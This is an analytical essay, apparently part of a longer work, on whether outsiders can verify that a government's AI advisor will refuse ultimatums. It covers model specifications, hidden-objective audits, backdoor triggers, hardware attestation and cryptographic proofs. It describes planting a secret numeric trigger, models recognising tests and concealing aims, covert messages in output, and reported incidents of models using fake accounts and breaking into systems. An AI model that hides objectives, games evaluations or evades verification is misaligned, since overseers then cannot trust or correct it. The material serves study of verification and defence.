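OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. Root rules, which are mostly prohibitions, come only from the document and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them. Below them are system rules set by OpenAI, then instructions from developers (customers who build products on the model), and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and the model may set one aside even if nobody explicitly asks it to. For example, a user who asks it to talk like a pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing.

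On the island, the government's programmers would be the developer and the leader would be a user. An order to withhold the missile count, or to refuse every ultimatum, would be a developer instruction, so the leader should not be able to undo it just by asking. But the programmers could quickly undo it, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. OpenAI could also override it with a system message that the programmers might never see. The company says it designed this ranking to give users and developers as much control as possible, but a leader who wants to make a commitment has to give up control.

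Root rules would be harder to change in a crisis, but OpenAI did not write them for decisions about garrisons. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. That would keep the garrison in place if it needs an order to leave, but it would be a concession if the garrison's standing orders were to withdraw unless told otherwise.

OpenAI acknowledges that the public document may leave out details and that its models do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI also revises the document often. The version described here is dated 27 October 2025, and UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to another dated 18 December. A new version does not change a model that a government is already running, so the rival would need to know which version the developer was following when it trained that model. Lawfare notes that the instructions given to a deployed model may also change quickly.

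### Anthropic's constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on judgement. The company wants its models to understand the reasons behind its wishes so that they can apply broad principles to new situations. When it announced the document, Anthropic acknowledged that firm rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it kept a few "hard constraints" for the most serious matters, such as helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties. Businesses that deploy Claude can adjust its other behaviour within limits Anthropic sets, and users can adjust it within limits those businesses allow.

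Good judgement is a drawback in an advisor that is supposed to refuse whatever happens. When an ultimatum arrives, a model that weighs consequences might decide that saving the garrison matters more than following its instructions. A rival that had read the model's constitution could encourage this by stressing the soldiers' lives in the ultimatum and offering them safe passage.

The constitution's honesty rules would also limit how an advisor could keep the missile count from the leader. Claude may decline to share information, but it should basically never lie. If the leader asked whether the garrison was well supplied, the advisor could not say yes when the depots were low. It could refuse to answer, as long as it also refused when the depots were full.

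Outsiders cannot tell from Claude's constitution how Anthropic resolves every conflict. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany complains that the constitution gives little context on how Anthropic uses it in training. He also finds it unclear where Anthropic's more specific guidelines come from and how they rank against each other.

A leader's advisor might not follow the public documents. OpenAI commits to some principles in every deployment, including that nobody should use its models to facilitate war crimes. It commits to others, such as openness about the rules a model follows, only in its own consumer products. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its "mainline, general-access" models and says some specialised models do not fully fit it. In 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. These models refuse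 less often when handling classified material.

A specification helps with only the first of the four things the rival must believe about a fixed reply, which is that a particular advisor will answer. It describes how that advisor should behave if it does answer.

### How closely models follow their specifications

Researchers have begun to measure how far models' behaviour departs from their developers' specifications. In *SpecEval* (2025), one model wrote test prompts for each statement in a developer's specification, the developer's models answered them, and another model judged the answers. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Claude's constitution.

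Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including both companies' specifications and several financial regulations. A panel of three models picked out the obligations that an AI system could keep or break in a single response. For each one, the researchers wrote a direct request, an embedded scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the mandatory rules that applied to it in OpenAI's specification, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of theirs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

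The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. The main judge was a Claude model, which might have favoured other Claude models. When Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies score the same answers, the ranking stayed the same, but one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best and worst models were only about 0.33 apart. A rival should therefore give little weight to a claim that an advisor is "88% compliant" unless it knows which model was the judge.

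Rhodes and Singer could not show that models follow their own maker's specification better than another company's, after allowing for the difficulty of each document. A model's compliance with a specification is therefore poor evidence of whose model is running. The study also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant requesting content that the providers prohibit. An auditor of a military advisor would need permission to make such requests.

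The advisor's occasional lapses on the island would matter mainly if the rival could predict them. If they came at random, an advisor that refused as instructed 84% of the time would still deter a rival that holds back whenever the chance of refusal is above 40%. But the rival chooses the wording of its ultimatum, and if it can find out which wordings make the advisor give way, it needs to send only one of them.

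An outside audit would probably look at cases where the advisor's principles conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and strong disagreement was a good predictor of contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. An ultimatum forces this kind of choice, between obeying a government's instructions and protecting the lives of a garrison.

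### What an auditor can examine

An auditor with query access can send the advisor messages and read its replies. If the advisor refuses 1,000 varied ultimatums in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident that the advisor would concede to fewer than 0.3% of ultimatums drawn from the same source.

A bluffing government would want the advisor to pass this test and still concede if a real ultimatum came. It could train the advisor to concede whenever a message contained a certain eight-digit number, then add that number to the real ultimatum. There are 100 million such numbers, so a million random guesses would have only a 1% chance of finding the right one.

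The advisor might also behave differently because it recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (October 2026) described a safety test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models had noticed they were being evaluated. According to the news page AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. An advisor with access to naval reports could easily recognise a test, because the reports would show the rival's fleet still in port.

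An auditor that has the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run its own copy without letting the government see the questions. It can also study what happens inside the model as the model answers, for instance whether the model seems to represent the idea of a test. The auditor still has to interpret these clues.

Training records can show what the developer taught the model. An auditor might search them for examples in which the model learned to concede, but would have to trust that the records were complete. Even an organisation that isn't trying to hide anything can miss some of its own records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set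 of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that the company found them only while gathering material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The evaluator's request improved the search, but a government that wanted to deceive its auditor could withhold records deliberately.

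Interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down, such as an engineer's late change to the instructions. If an auditor questions a dozen engineers separately, a lying government has to keep a dozen accounts consistent. But engineers on a military project might go to prison for telling the truth to a foreigner, and even honest staff can give misleading answers. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the outside evaluator treated this as very loose evidence, and that most of the evaluator's team concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

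### Audits of models with a planted secret

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much different kinds of access to a model help auditors. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores by exploiting supposed quirks in the automated system that rates answers during training. The researchers invented 52 quirks, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and taught them to the model through made-up documents. They also trained the model not to admit the aim when asked.

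Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that a rival should ask for more than query access, though the evidence is limited to one model and four teams. The training data also contained documents describing the quirks the teams were looking for, which a bluffing government would be unlikely to hand over.

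Later work has replaced the human teams with AI investigators. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI investigator found the same model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. The AI investigator did best with tools that only question the model, which a rival could use without access to the weights. But it had more trouble with models trained on examples of the behaviour than with models trained on documents describing it, and more still when the researchers had trained the models harder not to confess.

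These success rates determine how much a clean report should reassure the rival. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the advisor has a hidden instruction to concede, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If auditors find such an instruction three times in four, a clean report is four times as likely from an honest government as from a dishonest one, and the rival should become 80% confident that there is no instruction. If they find it 42% of the time, the rival should be only 63% confident, short of the almost 80% it needs for each of its four beliefs about the advisor. The experiments used only models that had a secret, so they do not measure how often an auditor would accuse an honest government.

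Better methods will not close the gap completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can implant behaviour that no feasible inspection would detect.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The outside evaluator in the Anthropic examples was METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its work for Anthropic is one of the best available examples of an outside check on an AI developer.

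In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the dangers of its own models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they are hiding. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

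Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

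A rival would distinguish an advisor that cannot concede from one that is merely inclined to refuse. If the advisor cannot send a withdrawal order, its hidden aims matter much less. Agreement based on a model's limits also becomes outdated when a more capable model replaces that model.

Examples that Anthropic included in the internal report but withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The rival, like the public, would see only what is released, and should expect it to be more flattering than what the government withholds, even if every released sentence is true.

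METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on another part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. An auditor of a secret military advisor would have no public record to use.

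Fuller access for auditors does not necessarily give the public more to read. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two, while the private version added that it was plausible the speedup did exceed that factor overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

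A trusted reader who sees the full text can partly make up for redactions. METR read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). An auditor of the leader's advisor could likewise tell the rival whether the redacted passages would change the verdict, though the rival would then have to trust the auditor about the redactions as well as the verdict.

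Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review, although it made no redactions and METR says its conclusions did not change. On the island, such a right would be dangerous because the government could suppress unfavorable reports. Suppose each audit has a 70% chance of exposing a hidden instruction. A cheating government would have a 30% chance of a clean report from one audit, but a 97% chance of at least one clean report if it secretly commissioned ten independent audits and published only the best. To prevent this, the government would have to name the auditor in advance and give up any say over publication. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing in a Japanese online newspaper, reports that Anthropic took a step in this direction in October, when it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, with no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

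### Whom the rival would accept as auditor

An auditor needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The leader's government can make a claim that is much narrower than "the risk of catastrophe is low" and easier to check, such as "This model, with these instructions, will refuse every ultimatum about the island until 1 March". A single concession in testing would disprove that claim.

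A domestic firm would be the simplest choice because it could get security clearances quickly and might already know the developer's systems. But the rival would doubt its independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies to act as a check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties. The leader's government would have far more power over a domestic auditor than Anthropic has over METR, since it could order the firm to lie and prosecute anyone who refused.

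It helps if an auditor has worked for competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so fierce competitors can accept the same examiner. But all four are American and can turn to the same courts if the examiner betrays them.

A neutral auditor, such as an institute in a third country, would have less reason to lie for either side. It might also be less competent, because few people know how to examine the most advanced models and most of those people work in a handful of countries. The leader's government would probably give it less access.

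In a joint team, the rival's own experts would work beside the leader's. The rival would have no reason to suspect its experts of covering up for the leader, and those experts would be strongly motivated to search thoroughly. In an invented example of how much this could matter, the rival again starts at 50% and no auditor raises a false alarm.

| Auditor | Chance of finding a hidden instruction | Chance of concealing what it finds | Rival's confidence after a clean report |
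|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic firm | 70% | 50% | 61% |
| Neutral body | 50% | 10% | 65% |
| Joint team | 70% | 0 | 77% |

Although the neutral body misses half of all hidden instructions, it does slightly better than the domestic firm because the rival believes its reports. The joint team does best, but even its clean report falls just short of the almost 80% that the rival needs.

A joint team might also fail to agree. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute drew different conclusions from the improved behaviour of newer models, even though their governments are allies. On the island, the leader's experts could say that the advisor refused every test because its makers had trained it well, and the rival's experts could say that it had recognised the tests.

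A joint team would be riskiest for the leader's government. If an expert copied the weights for the rival, the rival could test ultimatums on its own copy of the advisor until one succeeded. The government could keep the weights in a guarded room on its own territory, search everyone who left, and let the team report only whether the claim held. But the rival's experts could still easily remember a short phrase that made the advisor concede.

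## How attestation and cryptographic proofs could show which advisor is running

An audit might convince the rival that a certain model would refuse every ultimatum, but the leader's government could still run a different one. There are three main ways to check that the audited model is the one in use. The hardware can sign a report of what it has loaded, the government can supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a reply, or an inspector can repeat some of the computation.

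### From a published hash to a signed report

Hardware attestation starts with a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one digit among a model's billions of weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A government that publishes the hash of its advisor's weights and instructions commits itself to those exact files without showing them to anyone. If it hashes the instructions separately, it should first add a long random number to the text, or the rival could hash guesses such as "refuse every ultimatum about the island" until one matched.

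A hash does not show how a model behaves, so the auditors have to compute it themselves from the copy they examined. That copy must be the version the government will run. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights, which changes the hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that a signature on the original weights does not show that the compressed version came from them honestly. It proposes that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of the files, settings and software they used, so that others can repeat the process and compare hashes. In one trial without a record of the software environment, honest compression could have produced three different files, and the published file matched none of them.

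The government then loads the files into a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with current chips. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the machine's operating system never holds, and the data stays encrypted as it moves to and between the AI chips.

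As the software loads, the hardware computes its hash and signs the result in a report. The rival checks the signature, which can be traced to a master key held by the manufacturer, and compares the hash with the published one. The rival should also send a new random number for the hardware to include in the report, so that the government can't send an old report instead.

A measurement taken at launch would not reveal instructions added on the night of the ultimatum. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup, then signs a statement for every reply that ties together the model, its standing instructions, the input and the output. *KNOX* (2026) does something similar for systems of several models working together, so that nobody can secretly substitute one of them. Commercial services already offer part of this. According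 to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft service publishes a list of the model, software and instruction versions it has approved.

| Step | What the rival learns | Whom the rival must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The government publishes a hash | It has committed itself to certain files | The auditors, to have examined those same files |
| It loads the files into protected hardware | Other software on the machine cannot alter the advisor | The chip's designers and whoever guards the machine |
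| The hardware signs a measurement | Which files the machine loaded | The manufacturer that controls the master key |
| The rival compares the hashes | Whether the files match | Its own computers and staff |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) by under 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all. Trusting the manufacturer is a bigger obstacle. The leading makers of these chips are American, so if the leader's state were an American ally, the rival would have to believe that the US government had not pressed the manufacturer to sign a false report.

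### Proofs that a committed model produced a reply

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chipmaker. It convinces whoever checks it that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it would show that the committed model produced a particular reply from a particular prompt, while keeping the weights secret.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system of this kind, FlashProve, in November. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports its performance on a model with about 400 billion parameters, which uses only about 16 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). On one Nvidia H100 chip, FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second in passages of 1,024 tokens, and each proof takes up about 19 megabytes. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to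 read the same text.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. Solberg also notes that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply. The government could therefore cut "Refuse, unless the fleet sails" down to "Refuse" and still have a valid proof.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices of wording. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens took 41 to 50 times as long as producing them. The chance of a false proof passing is about 1 in 10³¹. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. An advisor that answered 50 questions a day, each with a proof, would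 reach that number in just over a year.

Both systems have to replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, because the usual arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. This changes the model enough that Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The auditors would therefore have to test the whole-number version, and the leader would have to use it.

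Song's system keeps the model's original arithmetic and checks random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. The system may work well for its intended purpose, which is to catch companies that secretly run a cheaper model. On the island, however, a government would only need to change one word, from "refuse" to "accept". Lowering that limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and a government could still change one word in a twenty-word reply.

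*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that also saves time by checking only a sampled path through the network. It takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a computation, while an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an entire computation on a 7-billion-parameter model.

These proofs can't deter an ultimatum on their own, because the advisor can't prove that the committed model produced a reply until after the rival has sent the ultimatum. The rival needs to know beforehand that only the committed model's reply will count. The government could build the garrison's communications equipment to reject any withdrawal order that lacks a valid proof, and let the rival inspect the equipment in peacetime. Even then, the leader might reach the garrison's commander some other way.

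### Repeating the computation

An inspector who has the model can rerun a prompt and check whether the reply is the same. But reruns often differ slightly even when the operator is honest, so a cheat can blame any mismatch on the hardware.

*DiFR* (2025) weakens this excuse by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the model's chance choices of wording. The inspector then compares each token with the one a trusted copy predicts. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished honest runs from runs with weights compressed to 4 bits each, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A version that also records some of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues) stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in its tests.

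*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes the excuse altogether. If the operator reports the hardware, the software and how many requests the machine processed together, the inspector can predict the output exactly. This worked for outputs from four types of Nvidia chip. The method is meant for an opponent who will exploit any gap but follows the rules when detection is likely, which fairly describes the leader in the crisis game.

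Exactness also matters because an advisor could hide messages in variation that inspectors cannot check, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* cites earlier work on this. The missile count is short enough to hide easily in the wording of a page about the weather. An exact match would rule out this use of random variation, but not a code that the government had built into the model's weights or instructions.

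Random sampling is better at catching a company that cheats every day than a government that needs to cheat only once. If an inspector repeats a random 5% of replies, a government that substitutes another model for 100 replies has a 99.4% chance of being caught, but one that substitutes only the reply to the ultimatum has a 5% chance. To be sure of catching that single substitution, the inspector would have to repeat every reply given during the crisis.

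| | Hardware attestation | Mathematical proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Under 7% | Roughly 40 to 90 times the original work | Up to one rerun per reply checked |
| What the checker must see | Hashes and signatures | The commitment, prompt, reply and proof | The weights, prompt, reply and seed |
| Main party to trust | The chipmaker and the machine's guards | Whoever wrote the checking software | The inspector |
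| Useful before the ultimatum? | Yes | Only with a rule that the reply must have a proof | Only as a check on earlier replies |

Attestation suits deterrence best because it can show that the committed advisor is running now. Cryptographic proofs are better for a rival that distrusts every chipmaker. Recomputation would expose the leader's private questions to the inspector, so the inspector would need the same isolation as the checkers who read the leader's mail.

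### Proposals for checks between states

Researchers have started to design such checks for treaties on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 mechanisms, grouped into six layers, for checking whether large-scale AI development and use follow agreed rules. They include sensors on AI chips that would help account for the chips' use. A workshop on the subject, the *AViD Workshop 2026*, covered protected hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and sensors.

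Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. FlashProve and Sable have since made one of those technologies much more practical. Inspections would still be useful on the island, where a joint team could seal the advisor's room and watch the door.

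These proposals mainly address large-scale AI, which needs big buildings and a lot of electricity. A second advisor would be far easier to hide. Solberg ran the 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card, so a leader could keep a similar one in a desktop computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that some checks would miss even large deployments that were not public.

### What can break the chain

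Cloud customers use protected hardware mainly to avoid having to trust the company running the machine. That company normally has a reputation to protect and keeps strangers out of the building. In the island crisis, the machine's owner is the party under suspicion, and it could take the hardware to a laboratory and spend months trying to extract the signing key. With that key, it could sign a false report that looked genuine. Song observes that attestation depends on the chipmaker's keys and internal software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as its power use. Joint custody would make tampering harder, but would also bring foreign observers closer to the leader's office.

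Someone could also break into the computers around the protected hardware. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run, though the institute had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, well within a two-day ultimatum.

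The test did not show that AI can defeat attestation. Protected hardware is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the rest of the machine. But the rival reads the signed report on an ordinary computer, and an intruder there could make a failed check look like a pass. An intruder on the leader's side could change the advisor's "refuse" to "accept" before it reaches the leader's screen. So each government would need to check signatures on its own simple, isolated machines.

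Digital signatures may become less secure. A large quantum computer could break most of those in use today, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the US plan for replacing them. One of the replacements, ML-DSA, is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some lattice problems of this kind.

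In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA and its companion encryption standard than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. It also needs a large quantum computer. The panel expects the attack to improve. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. On 3 December NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards, urged organisations to speed up the transition, and called for re-examining earlier projections in light of AI's progress.

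On 2 December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), issued a separate warning that is harder to assess. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and that it was unclear whether they were referring to Anthropic's research. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used to sign software, but did not say that anyone had broken those methods.

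A signature on an attestation only has to resist forgery until the crisis ends, while a secret message may need protection for decades. But manufacturers build signing keys into chips that stay in service for years, and the NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement. FlashProve and Sable rely on hashes instead of lattices, so the attack Anthropic reported does not apply to them.

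The rival also has to allow for forgery methods that the leader's government has discovered and kept secret. Suppose an honest government can always produce a valid report, and a dishonest one can forge it with probability f. A valid report is 1/f times as likely to come from an honest government as from a dishonest one, before considering how likely each is. A rival that starts out only 10% sure that the committed advisor is running, and needs to be 80% sure, needs 1/f to be at least 36. The total chance of forgery, including through stolen keys, pressure on the manufacturer and secret advances in mathematics, must therefore be below 3%. A rival that starts out 50% sure could accept a 25% chance of forgery.

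### What a perfect attestation leaves open

If nobody could forge a report, the rival could be certain which advisor was running and that nobody had changed it. The rival would still have to believe that the leader will consult no other advisor and will not overrule this one. To be 40% sure of both, it must be about 63% sure of each, compared with almost 80% when all four beliefs were in doubt. If it is only 50% sure of each, it expects a refusal 25% of the time, so it sends the ultimatum.

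A signed reply shows what the attested advisor recommended, but the leader can ignore the recommendation. The signature would at least let others prove later that he had overruled a refusal. In the crisis game, that embarrassment would have to outweigh the 3 an informed leader gains by saving the garrison.

The attestation also doesn't show what the advisor has read. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* publishes only a hash of each private input, so the rival could confirm that the advisor used the input the government had committed to, but not that the stock reports were missing from it. The government could run a small program on the protected hardware to search every input for stock figures and report only whether it found any. The rival could approve the program's code in advance. The program would catch a table of missile numbers, but probably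 not a prearranged phrase that stood for them.

The leader may also learn the count from a person. Attestation can help close only one of the eight channels, the one through the advisor. If the rival is 95% sure that each channel is closed, becoming certain about the advisor channel would raise its confidence that all eight are closed only from 66% to 70%.

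## How a rival with superhuman analysis would test the claims

The leader's government chooses to supply the evidence in audits and signed reports, but the rival also has evidence that nobody meant to give it, such as the leader's past decisions and speeches. By analysing this material better than any human staff could, an AI system might work out whether the leader has seen the missile count. It could study the leader's decisions, words and reactions, the choice to remain ignorant, and the behaviour of a copy of the advisor. The closest evidence on how well this would work comes from betting markets, lie detection and forecasting contests.

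### What the leader's decisions reveal

A leader who knew that the depots were low might cancel an exercise, or speak more softly about fishing rights near the island. Suppose the rival starts with a 10% suspicion that the leader has looked, and its AI finds a decision that is 1.2 times as likely from an informed leader as from an ignorant one. That decision raises the suspicion only to 12%. But if the AI finds 20 such decisions and they are independent, their ratios multiply to 1.2²⁰, or about 38. The odds that the leader has looked then rise from 1:9 to about 38:9, a probability of 81%. In the crisis game, the rival threatens once its suspicion exceeds 60%, which takes 15 such decisions.

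All 20 decisions point the same way in this example, which would rarely happen. If informed leaders choose the cautious option 60% of the time and ignorant leaders 50%, a cautious choice is 1.2 times as likely from an informed leader and a bold one is 0.8 times as likely. A typical informed leader would make 12 cautious choices and 8 bold ones, for a combined ratio of 1.2¹² × 0.8⁸, or about 1.5. The rival's suspicion would rise from 10% to 14%. Reaching a ratio of 38 would typically take about 180 decisions.

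Decisions also depend on one another. If the 20 decisions came from four plans, each of which led to five orders, the rival would have only four pieces of evidence. Their combined ratio would be about 2.1, and the suspicion would reach 19% instead of 81%. A new and nervous defence minister could make every decision more cautious without anybody having mentioned missiles, and an AI that missed this connection would confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

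Researchers have tried this sort of inference on Polymarket, an online market where people bet on future events. Six new accounts earned about $1.2 million by betting on an American and Israeli strike on Iran in the hours before it happened on 28 February 2026. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 markets for signs of inside knowledge, such as unusually large bets placed shortly before an event. The bets they flagged won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. But profitability was one of the signs they screened for, and they could not rule out coincidence because they had no direct evidence of what the bettors knew.

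A test by Gomez-Cram and colleagues deals more carefully with dependence between bets. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, explains that it keeps an account's choice of events, timing and stakes, but reverses the direction of its bets at random, 10,000 times. It reverses all the bets on one event together, so ten bets on the same election do not count as ten successes. About 3% of accounts did significantly better than their randomised versions. On events the researchers had set aside, 44% of the accounts classed as skilled kept that label.

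As Nechepurenko points out, the test cannot show that a successful bettor had secret information, since someone who is good at predicting basketball would pass it too. A leader with sound instincts might also look informed. The test needs at least ten events per account, and few leaders face ten crises over an island. In April 2026 American prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. To prove the charge, they have to show what he had access to, and they cannot do that from betting patterns alone.

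A rival could also mistake someone who copies an insider for an insider. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the professional traders who make most of the profits appear to follow the traders most likely to be insiders. Similarly, an uninformed leader who copied a well-informed ally's precautions would leave the same trail as an informed one.

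This kind of analysis mainly threatens leaders who looked early and acted on what they learned. Other informed leaders can avoid leaving a trace in their decisions. Similarly, Mitts and Ofir's screen cannot catch traders who deliberately keep their bets small. A leader who read the count and changed nothing would give up the chance to refill the depots, worth 1 in the crisis game, but could still use the knowledge when the ultimatum came. A leader who telephoned the advisor on the night of the ultimatum would have made no earlier informed decisions for the rival to study.

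### What speech, text and reactions reveal

AI systems can now extract a lot from ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to their real names on LinkedIn. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly, named the wrong person 25 times and declined to guess 86 times. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

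The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists. It identified nine and got two wrong, as far as they could tell from checking the matches themselves. They warn that the forum result probably overstates how many people the agent could find, because someone who links to their own LinkedIn page is not trying hard to hide. They think the low rate of wrong guesses is more likely to hold elsewhere. In their view, the agent uses the same clues as a skilled investigator but costs less.

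The agent worked by matching clues to public records, and no public record shows whether a leader has seen a number. The method would be more useful for finding a leak. The rival's AI might link an anonymous complaint about empty depots to a particular officer, then find that the officer had dinner with the leader a week later. The dinner would show that the leader could have heard the count, but not that the officer mentioned it.

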